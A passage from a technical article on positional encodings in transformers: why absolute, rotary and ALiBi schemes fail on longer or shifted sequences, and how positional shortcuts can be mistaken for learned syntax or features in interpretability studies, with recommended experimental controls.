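| Token half a sequence back | fails | fails |

With absolute embeddings, the head can't find the previous token because all the new positions share one vector and so get the same score, but it can find the first token, which has its own trained vector. With rotary embeddings, the first token is hard to find because its distance grows at every step. No fixed distance works for the third target either, because it is half a sequence away, which is 10 tokens at length 20 and 40 at length 80.

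Some of these failures occur because training does not reach a solution that the encoding can represent. An attention score that rises steadily with distance would pick out the first token at any length. Rotary embeddings can produce such a score over the lengths in question, but fitting did not produce one. Likewise, sinusoidal vectors are defined at every position, and some query-key matrix finds the previous token at all lengths, but the fitted matrix was right at only 45% of new positions at length 60 and 34% at length 128.

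Han and colleagues then trained small transformers on seven tasks with five position schemes. In the one-layer, one-head setting, six of the 35 combinations reached an accuracy of at least 0.5 on longer sequences. All six had a predicted success rate of 1.00, and none of the others had a predicted rate above 0.36. This strongly supports the theory within its scope, but the prediction was no more accurate than the existing rule of thumb that relative schemes extend fixed distances and absolute schemes extend fixed positions.

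The theory covers only heads that use position alone, and it implies that such a head cannot single out the previous token with ALiBi, because the penalty grows linearly with distance and the current token always scores highest. Yet a trained ALiBi head in Singh and colleagues' experiments found the previous token with about 0.97 accuracy. It probably used content to lower the current token's score, as GPT-2's later previous-token heads do. When the target was two places back, it failed, with an accuracy of 0.11 to 0.13.

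### Overlooked information within the training length

Absolute embeddings can also fail at positions seen in training. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) reused the task from Bietti and colleagues, in which a trigger token always precedes the same token within a sequence. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and checked the first layer's weights for a link from each position to the one before it. With absolute embeddings, most of these links were missing beyond position 128. A model with relative positions had learned over 90% of the links it needed.

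They explain this with a result of Bietti and colleagues for one idealised training step. The step strengthens the link from position $t$ to position $t-1$ roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{t}\,P(\text{first trigger at position } t-1).$$

Both factors tend to be small late in the sequence. Even if the first trigger were equally likely to appear at any position, the link at position 200 would be strengthened about a twentieth as much as the link at position 10.

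The missing links matter when a trigger first appears after position 128, because the first layer then fails to attach the trigger's identity to the token that follows it. When the trigger returns, the induction head has nothing to match, so the model fails to use the answer even though it is in the input. Such sequences are rare in this task, so these failures would barely lower average accuracy.

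The relative version has its own weakness. In Wang and Sato's design, the current token's vector has to match a vector for "one place back", so the model learns a separate link for each token in the vocabulary and has none for an unfamiliar token. The absolute version still attends from an unfamiliar token to the previous one, because its links depend only on position.

### Absolute position through the causal mask

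Using a rotary encoding removes a model's dependence on the absolute indices it receives, but the causal mask still provides information about absolute position. Adding 256 to every index does not change how many tokens each position can attend to, so a rotary model can pass the shift test perfectly even if its output depends on how far a token is from the start of the sequence.

This also explains why nearby vectors resemble each other even in untrained models, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* reports. With nearly even attention, the output at position 10 is an average of ten value vectors and the output at position 11 is an average of the same ten and one more. If the value vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions $n$ and $m$, with $n < m$, is

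$$\sqrt{n/m}.$$

This gives 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, and 0.5 for positions 10 and 40. In untrained six-layer models with no position signal, the nearer of two earlier positions had the more similar vector about half the time for the token embeddings and at least 97% of the time after the first layer. Training on four tasks, including addition and reversing digits, lowered the share after the first layer to between 80% and 95%. Unusually large starting weights removed the pattern because attention was then no longer close to even.

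Stacking layers also favours the start of the sequence. Suppose every head spreads its attention evenly in "dog bites man". After one layer, "man" draws a third of its information from each word, but "bites" has by then already mixed in half of "dog". The shares change with depth:

| Layers | from "dog" | from "bites" | from "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
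| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the first token's share approaches 1 even when attention is uneven, as long as the weights stay bounded. Their model consists of attention alone, whereas a real transformer adds each layer's output to the existing vector. This preserves much of the current token, so the theorem describes a tendency and not the actual shares. They also found that a preference for nearby tokens, as in ALiBi or rotary embeddings, counteracts this drift towards the start.

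Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position remains in trained rotary models. They predicted each attention score from the distance between the two tokens, fitting a separate value for each distance, and then added the absolute positions to see how much more variation these explained. The average gain was only 1.4% to 1.8% in versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, although it reached 24% in one Mistral head. The gain was concentrated at the start of the sequence, at 25% to 31% for the first five positions and below 2% for positions 25 to 50.

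Removing the causal mask from the trained models reduced the average gain to 35% of its original size in Llama, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of terms in the softmax denominator. But their measure uses scores before softmax, which the denominator in the same head cannot affect. At least some of the mask's influence must therefore come through what earlier layers write into the residual stream. These percentages are approximate because the models were not trained to work without the mask.

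### Positional work in a single rotary head

Rotary embeddings can also change which heads handle position. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, trained six-layer models to find two trigger words in a random sequence and classify the distance between them. When they switched off one head at a time in the rotary model, removing one first-layer head reduced accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had almost no effect. A model with no position signal showed no such pattern, and neither did a rotary model trained to count trigger words, a task where position is irrelevant.

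Further tests suggest that a single head is enough for this task. Accuracy stayed close to its best when only one or two heads used rotary embeddings. When Gu and colleagues added absolute position vectors at the input, processing for the task spread across several heads in the first layer but became concentrated again in deeper layers.

An attention design from DeepSeek spread positional processing more evenly across heads. Each head adds an attention score computed with rotary embeddings to one computed without them. This design was less accurate than ordinary rotary attention at classifying distances (88% versus 93%) but more accurate at counting trigger words (97% versus 69%). Gu and colleagues suspect that concentrating positional processing in one head contributes to rotary models' difficulties with long sequences, but they have not tested this.

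### Random offsets in training

An easier remedy is to keep the absolute embeddings and start each training sequence at a random position, as Reddy did. The whole input has to shift, because training on sentences at different places within inputs that always started at position 1 did not protect GPT-2 or OPT from position shifts.

The direct evidence for this remedy is encouraging but limited. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Kiyono and colleagues in which training a translation model with shifted position embeddings improved its results on lengths inside and outside the training range. Singh and colleagues cite 2023 work by Ruoss and colleagues in which using random position indices during training restored performance on longer sequences. That result fits Singh and colleagues' explanation, because random indices train the vectors that would otherwise keep their starting values.

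Random offsets handle shifts more completely than they handle longer sequences. Suppose a model trains on 16-token sequences placed at random among 48 positions. Every position vector gets trained, but no two tokens in a training sequence are more than 15 places apart. In a 48-token input, 528 of the 1,128 pairs of different positions are further apart than that. With one-hot codes, the scores for those pairs keep their starting values. Learned vectors may do better if they form a smooth curve like GPT-2's helix, because pairs at similar distances then get similar scores.

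Drawing increasing indices with random gaps, such as 3, 7, 8 and 20, would also cover the larger distances. But the previous token would not always be one index back, so the head would have to learn to find the nearest lower index, which is a harder rule.

Both versions also give each link between positions less training, because the model has more links to learn, as Reddy's did. But random offsets might help with the missing links that Wang and Sato found, because high indices would sometimes fall early in a sequence, where the first trigger usually appears. A shift test at several offsets, including both ends of the range, would show whether training has covered the whole table.

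## How positional features are mistaken for learned task structure

Researchers often study what a model has learned by looking for parts that match the structure of its task, such as a head that finds the answer or the subject of a verb. Such a match can mislead if the answer is always in the same place, because a model that reads one fixed position then gives the same outputs as a model that recognises the answer, and their attention patterns can be the same too.

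### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose each input has three letters and one digit, followed by a question mark, and the model must output the digit. In all the training data the digit is third, as in "k m 7 r ?". An attention head at the question mark could learn to attend to the digit or to the third position. Both rules score 100% on this data, and both produce a heat map with a bright third column. More data of this kind can't show which rule the head learned, because the two rules agree on every example.

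If the digit is equally likely to be in any slot, the role rule still scores 100%, but the slot rule finds the digit only a quarter of the time. Five such examples are enough to tell the rules apart, because the slot rule has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. The difference can be hard to see when these examples are a small part of a larger test set. If the digit is in slot 3 in 90% of the examples and in a random slot in the rest, the slot rule scores 92.5%.

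A head can also use both rules at once. Suppose it adds 4 to the score of slot 3 and 4 to the score of any digit. On the original data, slot 3 scores 8 higher than every other position and gets more than 0.99 of the attention. The heat map depends only on this total, so it doesn't show how much of the 8 comes from position. If the digit moves to slot 1, slots 1 and 3 each get 0.49 of the attention.

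The original data also fits a distance rule, because slot 3 is always two places before the question mark. Training can favour a positional rule over the role rule because the same position vectors recur in every sequence.

### Copying from a fixed distance

In one set of small experiments, attention-only models learned to continue 24-letter sequences, each a random six-letter block repeated four times. An induction head could solve this task by matching letters. One model had two ordinary layers, and another had a single layer, modified to make induction possible by mixing part of each token's key into the next token's key.

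The correct letter is also always five places before the current one, so the model doesn't need to match letters. In the one-layer model, the weights and attention patterns suggested that two of the four heads copied from this distance, while the other two made recent letters less likely.

The test used sequences that started with two different blocks, such as XYZRST and ABCDEF. The last twelve letters then repeated either the first block or the second. The table compares the models' losses, where lower is better, with the number of letters that three simple rules would get right:

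| Rule or model | XYZRST twice | ABCDEF twice |
|---|---|---|
| Induction by content | 10 of 12 right | 11 of 12 right |
| Copying from five places back | 6 of 12 right | 12 of 12 right |
| Reading the first block by position | 12 of 12 right | 0 of 12 right |
| One-layer model | loss 0.99 | loss 0.73 |
| Two-layer model | loss 0.73 | loss 6.42 |

The two models had similar losses on ordinary sequences (1.24 and 1.40) but behave very differently here. Induction cannot explain the two-layer model's loss of 6.42, because nearly every letter in that continuation follows a letter it has followed before. The result fits a rule that reads the first block by position. The one-layer model's loss changes in the direction that fixed-distance copying predicts, but only slightly. A strict distance rule would be wrong about half the letters when XYZRST returns, which should raise the loss much more, so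 this model probably mixes several rules.

Changing the block length would be a more direct test. With five-letter blocks, copying from five places back would repeat the current letter, while an induction head would still work.

### Counting between brackets

Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Counting*, trained small models on sequences of 512 tokens, mostly zeros and ones, in which brackets marked off four regions. The models had to count the ones in each region. Each model had an encoder layer to read the sequence and a decoder layer to produce the counts, with one attention head in each layer.

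The most accurate models had no position embeddings. In the best model, each 1 in the encoder attended to the brackets before it, which was enough to mark the region it belonged to. The decoder then attended to the 1s in the relevant region.

The best model with absolute embeddings had a similar content pattern in its encoder, but its heads also favoured certain locations. On a single heat map, a bright spot at one of these locations could be mistaken for a region boundary. Golkar and colleagues plotted the content and position parts of the attention separately, and the preferences appeared in the position part, although no location in the task is special. The decoder had similar preferences, so tokens at different locations contributed differently to the count. The model estimated the counts with ad hoc rules and was much less accurate than the best models without position embeddings.

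Models without position embeddings can make a related mistake by relying on a quantity that never changes in training. If the decoder attended equally to the $n$ ones in a region and to nothing else, its output would be the same average for every $n$. It therefore needs something constant to compare the ones with. One model used the closing brackets, of which there were always four. If all scores are equal, the ones get a share of

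$$\frac{n}{n+4}.$$

With only three regions, the share becomes $n/(n+3)$. Five ones then give a share of 0.625, which would have corresponded to 6.7 ones in training. This model kept its accuracy on sequences of 300 tokens but failed with three regions. Some other solutions used the number of zeros, which is about half the sequence length. These failed on shorter sequences but worked with three regions. All of the solutions did well on ordinary test data. Moving the regions around would not have exposed either problem, because it changes neither the number of regions nor the sequence length.

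### Word pairs in fixed places

Training on words in fixed positions can also leave a model unable to use what it learned when those words appear in other positions. In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, Wibisono and Wang (2024) trained transformers on six-word sentences that began with one word of a pair and ended with its partner, with four unrelated words in between. A model that always predicts the last word correctly seems to have learned the pairs, so one might expect it to complete a prompt that contains two pairs and the first word of a third.

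Accuracy on such prompts was at most 1%, whether the model had one layer or five, learned or sinusoidal embeddings, or narrow or wide vectors. Wibisono and Wang also proved that a model with the lowest possible training loss would respond to a five-word prompt with the partner of the first word instead of the partner of the fifth. Given a shorter prompt, it would output one of the unrelated words. Such a model has learned the pairs, but its rule is that word 6 is the partner of word 1. The near-zero accuracies are consistent with this, but they don't confirm which wrong word the trained models output.

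The opposite mistake is possible when the prompt matches the training format. In another experiment, a five-layer transformer read sentences in which a country's three-letter Olympic code always came straight after the country, while its capital could appear anywhere. Given one to five examples in the prompt, the model completed country-code pairs with 77% to 100% accuracy, but country-capital pairs with only 0% to 34%. A model that had memorised which code follows each country would do just as well on the codes without using the examples, so the high accuracy is not clear evidence of learning from the prompt. Testing the model with misleading examples, such as countries followed by the wrong codes, would show whether it uses them.

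The low accuracy for capitals also shows that varying the position in training is not always enough. If a capital can be anywhere in the sentence, the word right after a country is usually something else, so training does little to make the model predict the capital there.

### Syntax heads and the nearest word

The best-known cases come from early studies of BERT. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of the 144 heads in BERT's base version as a simple parser. For each word, the head's guess was the other word that received the most attention. A head that links adjectives to their nouns seems to have learned grammar, but in English the noun usually comes right after the adjective. The researchers therefore compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed offset, such as "always choose the next word":

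| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Noun to the noun it modifies ("stock" to "market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Adjective to noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Subject to verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Passive auxiliary to verb ("was" to "eaten") | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Determiner to noun ("the" to "dog") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object to verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |

For nouns that modify nouns, the attention head is no more accurate than always choosing the next word. For objects, it is right more than twice as often as the offset, so position alone cannot explain its attention. The first, second and fourth rows of the table describe this same head. Its lead over the offset ranges from 0.2 to 42 percentage points, so testing a single relation would have given a poor idea of what it does. Equal accuracy does not prove that a head follows the offset, since two rules can each be right 70% of the time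 without being right on the same words.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the comparison with a larger BERT and added a version with random weights. For adjectives and their nouns, the best trained head was right 84.0% of the time, the best random head 11.1%, and the most common offset 78.7%. The trained head's large lead over the random head is therefore not strong evidence of learned syntax, since a fixed offset does almost as well. For objects, the figures are 86.4%, 12.9% and 40.5%. A random model is a poor substitute for a positional baseline because it has not learned the preference for nearby words that the trained model may be using.

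A rule based on distance alone picks the same offset every time, so it can't do better than always picking the most common one. BERT's absolute position embeddings allow a rule that picks a different offset at each position, so a table of the best offset for each position would be a stricter baseline.

Some heads are sensitive to both syntax and distance. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) reports one head that links adjectives to nouns at most two positions away and another that handles more distant nouns. Calling either one "the adjective head" would leave out its distance limit.

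A head can pass the offset test and still have only partial control over the output. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. These heads find the subject at least 10% more often than the best offset does. The test sentences began with phrases like "The flower by the bed is", where the word just before the verb is a distractor and not the subject. The researchers forced all four heads to attend only to "bed" and checked whether the model then preferred "made", which suits the bed, to "blooming", which suits the flower. They put the result on a scale:

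$$\sigma = \frac{P - P_{\text{bed}}}{P_{\text{flower}} - P_{\text{bed}}}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of "blooming" when the only choices are "blooming" and "made", and the other two terms are the same probability after "The bed is" and "The flower is". A value of 1 means the model treats the flower as the subject, and 0 means it treats the bed as the subject.

The intervention lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. Four randomly chosen heads had a larger effect than the four syntax heads in 12% of simulations on this measure, but in only 3.5% on a measure that covers all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model also represents the subject elsewhere, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training.

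Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the wider problem as a gap between plausible explanations, which match human intuition, and faithful ones, which correctly predict the effect of changing the model. The explanation that a head tracks syntax is plausible if the head's heat map resembles a parse, but only an intervention can show whether it is faithful.

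### Position in sparse autoencoder features

The same confusion can affect the features that researchers extract from a model's internal vectors with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature, and researchers usually name it after the inputs that activate it most.

In GPT-2 small, the input to the first layer is a token vector plus a position vector, so an autoencoder can be run on every combination of the two. In one autoencoder with 24,576 features, averaging each feature's activation over all tokens at every position revealed about 50 positional features. Each responds to a range of neighbouring positions, almost regardless of the token.

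Positional features are easy to recognise when every token can occur at every position, but much harder to spot when the dataset has a fixed format. If the answer always came between positions 20 and 30, a feature for that range would be most active on answers, and a researcher who looked only at the examples that activate it most might call it an answer feature.

Position can also distort features that respond to content. The autoencoder was trained on sequences of 128 tokens. Beyond that length, features for earlier positions became active again and token features became unreliable. One feature that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also responded to "leep" late in a sequence. The likely cause is a position vector absent from the autoencoder's training data, but the response could be mistaken for a second meaning of the feature. Autoencoders trained on Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings,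 do not seem to have this problem.

### A probe for word number

In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda asked whether GPT-2 small tracks which word a token belongs to, as well as the token's index. The prompts had a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words, each between one and three tokens long. A probe predicted each word's place among the seven from the model's internal vector at the word's last token, about a third of the way through the network.

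The probe worked, but later words also tend to have higher token indices. If word lengths of one, two and three tokens are equally likely, the best guess from the index alone is right about 55% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. A probe accuracy of 50% would therefore be no evidence that the model counts words.

Nanda partly addressed this problem by comparing tokens at the same index. The probe's predictions still tended towards the correct word number, most clearly for the early words, so it was not relying on position alone.

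Whether a token starts with a space is another clue to which word it belongs to, because most one-token words start with a space and the later pieces of longer words do not. When a word ends at the fourth token after the opening, the chance that this token belongs to the third word or a later one is 44% if it starts with a space and 14% if it doesn't. A probe could combine this clue with the token's index and do better than it would with position alone, without counting words.

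Nanda proposes a dataset in which each position is equally common for each word number, so that, for example, third and fourth words end at position 25 equally often. A successful probe on such data would show only that information about the word number is present. To learn whether the model uses it, Nanda suggests removing the probe's directions from the internal vectors and checking whether any attention patterns change.

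The evidence is better for names. In a GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence, some heads pass on whether the correct name came first or second. This signal still worked when researchers transferred it between sentence templates in which the names had different indices. The heads therefore represent the order of the names rather than their absolute positions.

### When position is the right answer

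Positional attention is appropriate when the task depends on position. Wibisono and Wang trained models on four-token sequences in which the last token repeats the first. One-layer models with learned or sinusoidal embeddings scored 100%, while a one-layer model without a position signal scored 30%. Attending to the first position is the correct solution here, and it has no more meaningful role to find.

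Even so, a model could have the correct positional pattern without learning a general rule. Accuracy fell to zero on test sequences whose first token had never come first during training. Copying whichever token came first would have worked on these sequences too, so the models had learned something narrower.

Previous-token heads are another legitimate case, since induction depends on them. They can also support tasks that seem to be about meaning. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model distinguish the senses of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest Pythia model, one head gave an average of 76% of its attention to the informative word, and this attention increased during training along with the model's ability to separate the senses.

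The informative word always came just before the ambiguous one. When the researchers inserted a phrase between them, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", so it was acting as a previous-token head. Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly".

An earlier check had suggested instead that the first head was sensitive to content, because it gave more attention to the informative words than to previous tokens in general. The two results are compatible if position confines the head to the previous token and content changes how much attention that token gets.

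Rivière and Trott then disabled the two heads, separately and together, by setting their query and key weights to zero. The model lost more of its ability to separate the senses than when they disabled other heads in the same layer, and the head that attends one token back mattered most late in training. That head's attention pattern is mostly positional, but its value vectors carry the meaning of "marinated" or "friendly" to the next word, so it contributes to disambiguation even though it is not a dedicated disambiguation head.

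A narrow set of prompts can make a head look more positional than it is. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined a head in another Pythia model that earlier research had labeled a previous-token head based on a single task. On 150 varied texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### Controls for a study

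The most useful control is to vary the slot, either in the training data to teach a model the role rule, or only in the test data to find out what an existing model does. The number of items, the length and the starting index should also vary, because the counting models relied on quantities that would have stayed constant if only the slot had been randomized.

Matched inputs then show which rule a model follows. In the four-slot task, a few small changes separate all three rules:

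| Input | Slot rule: third token | Distance rule: two before "?" | Role rule: the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| k m 7 r ? | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 m k r ? | k | k | 7 |
| z k m 7 r ? | m | 7 | 7 |
| k m 7 z r ? | 7 | z | 7 |

The longer inputs should stay within the lengths used in training, so that untrained position vectors don't affect the answers.

A position-only baseline shows how high a score can be reached using position alone. For a task, it is the score from always reading the single best slot. For an attention head, it is the score from always attending at the most common offset or, with absolute embeddings, from attending to the best position for each index. For a probe, it is the accuracy of predicting the label from the index alone.

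Ablation, removing a component and measuring the effect, needs its own controls. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a natural way of removing a head from GPT-2 small does not isolate that head, because it zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix has mixed all the heads together. The correct method zeroes the head's own result before the mixing. The effects from the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.06), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

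GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on a copying task, so a head could matter without changing many answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Huang chose five heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. The five heads also affected an unrelated arithmetic task, and a larger repeat of the experiment did not show that their role was specific to copying. Setting a head's output to zero also creates vectors that did not occur in training, so Huang recommends checking the result by replacing the output with its average instead.

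These controls show that the heads matter, but not how they find the answer. Each prompt in the copying task contains four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model must supply the fourth. The answer is therefore always the fourth token, four places before the last token. Huang does not claim that the heads perform induction, and this design could not show that they do. Varying the length of the list or adding words between the two copies would distinguish induction from a positional rule.

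Ablation is more informative on inputs where the positional rule gives the wrong answer. Chou and Hoang switched off attention on the misleading test examples from their odd-or-even task. In one-layer models that relied on the first number, this raised accuracy by 42 percentage points, which suggests that attention helped produce the wrong answers even though it never concentrated on that number. In two-layer models that had learned the true rule, it lowered accuracy by an average of 28 points, although the effect varied widely between runs.
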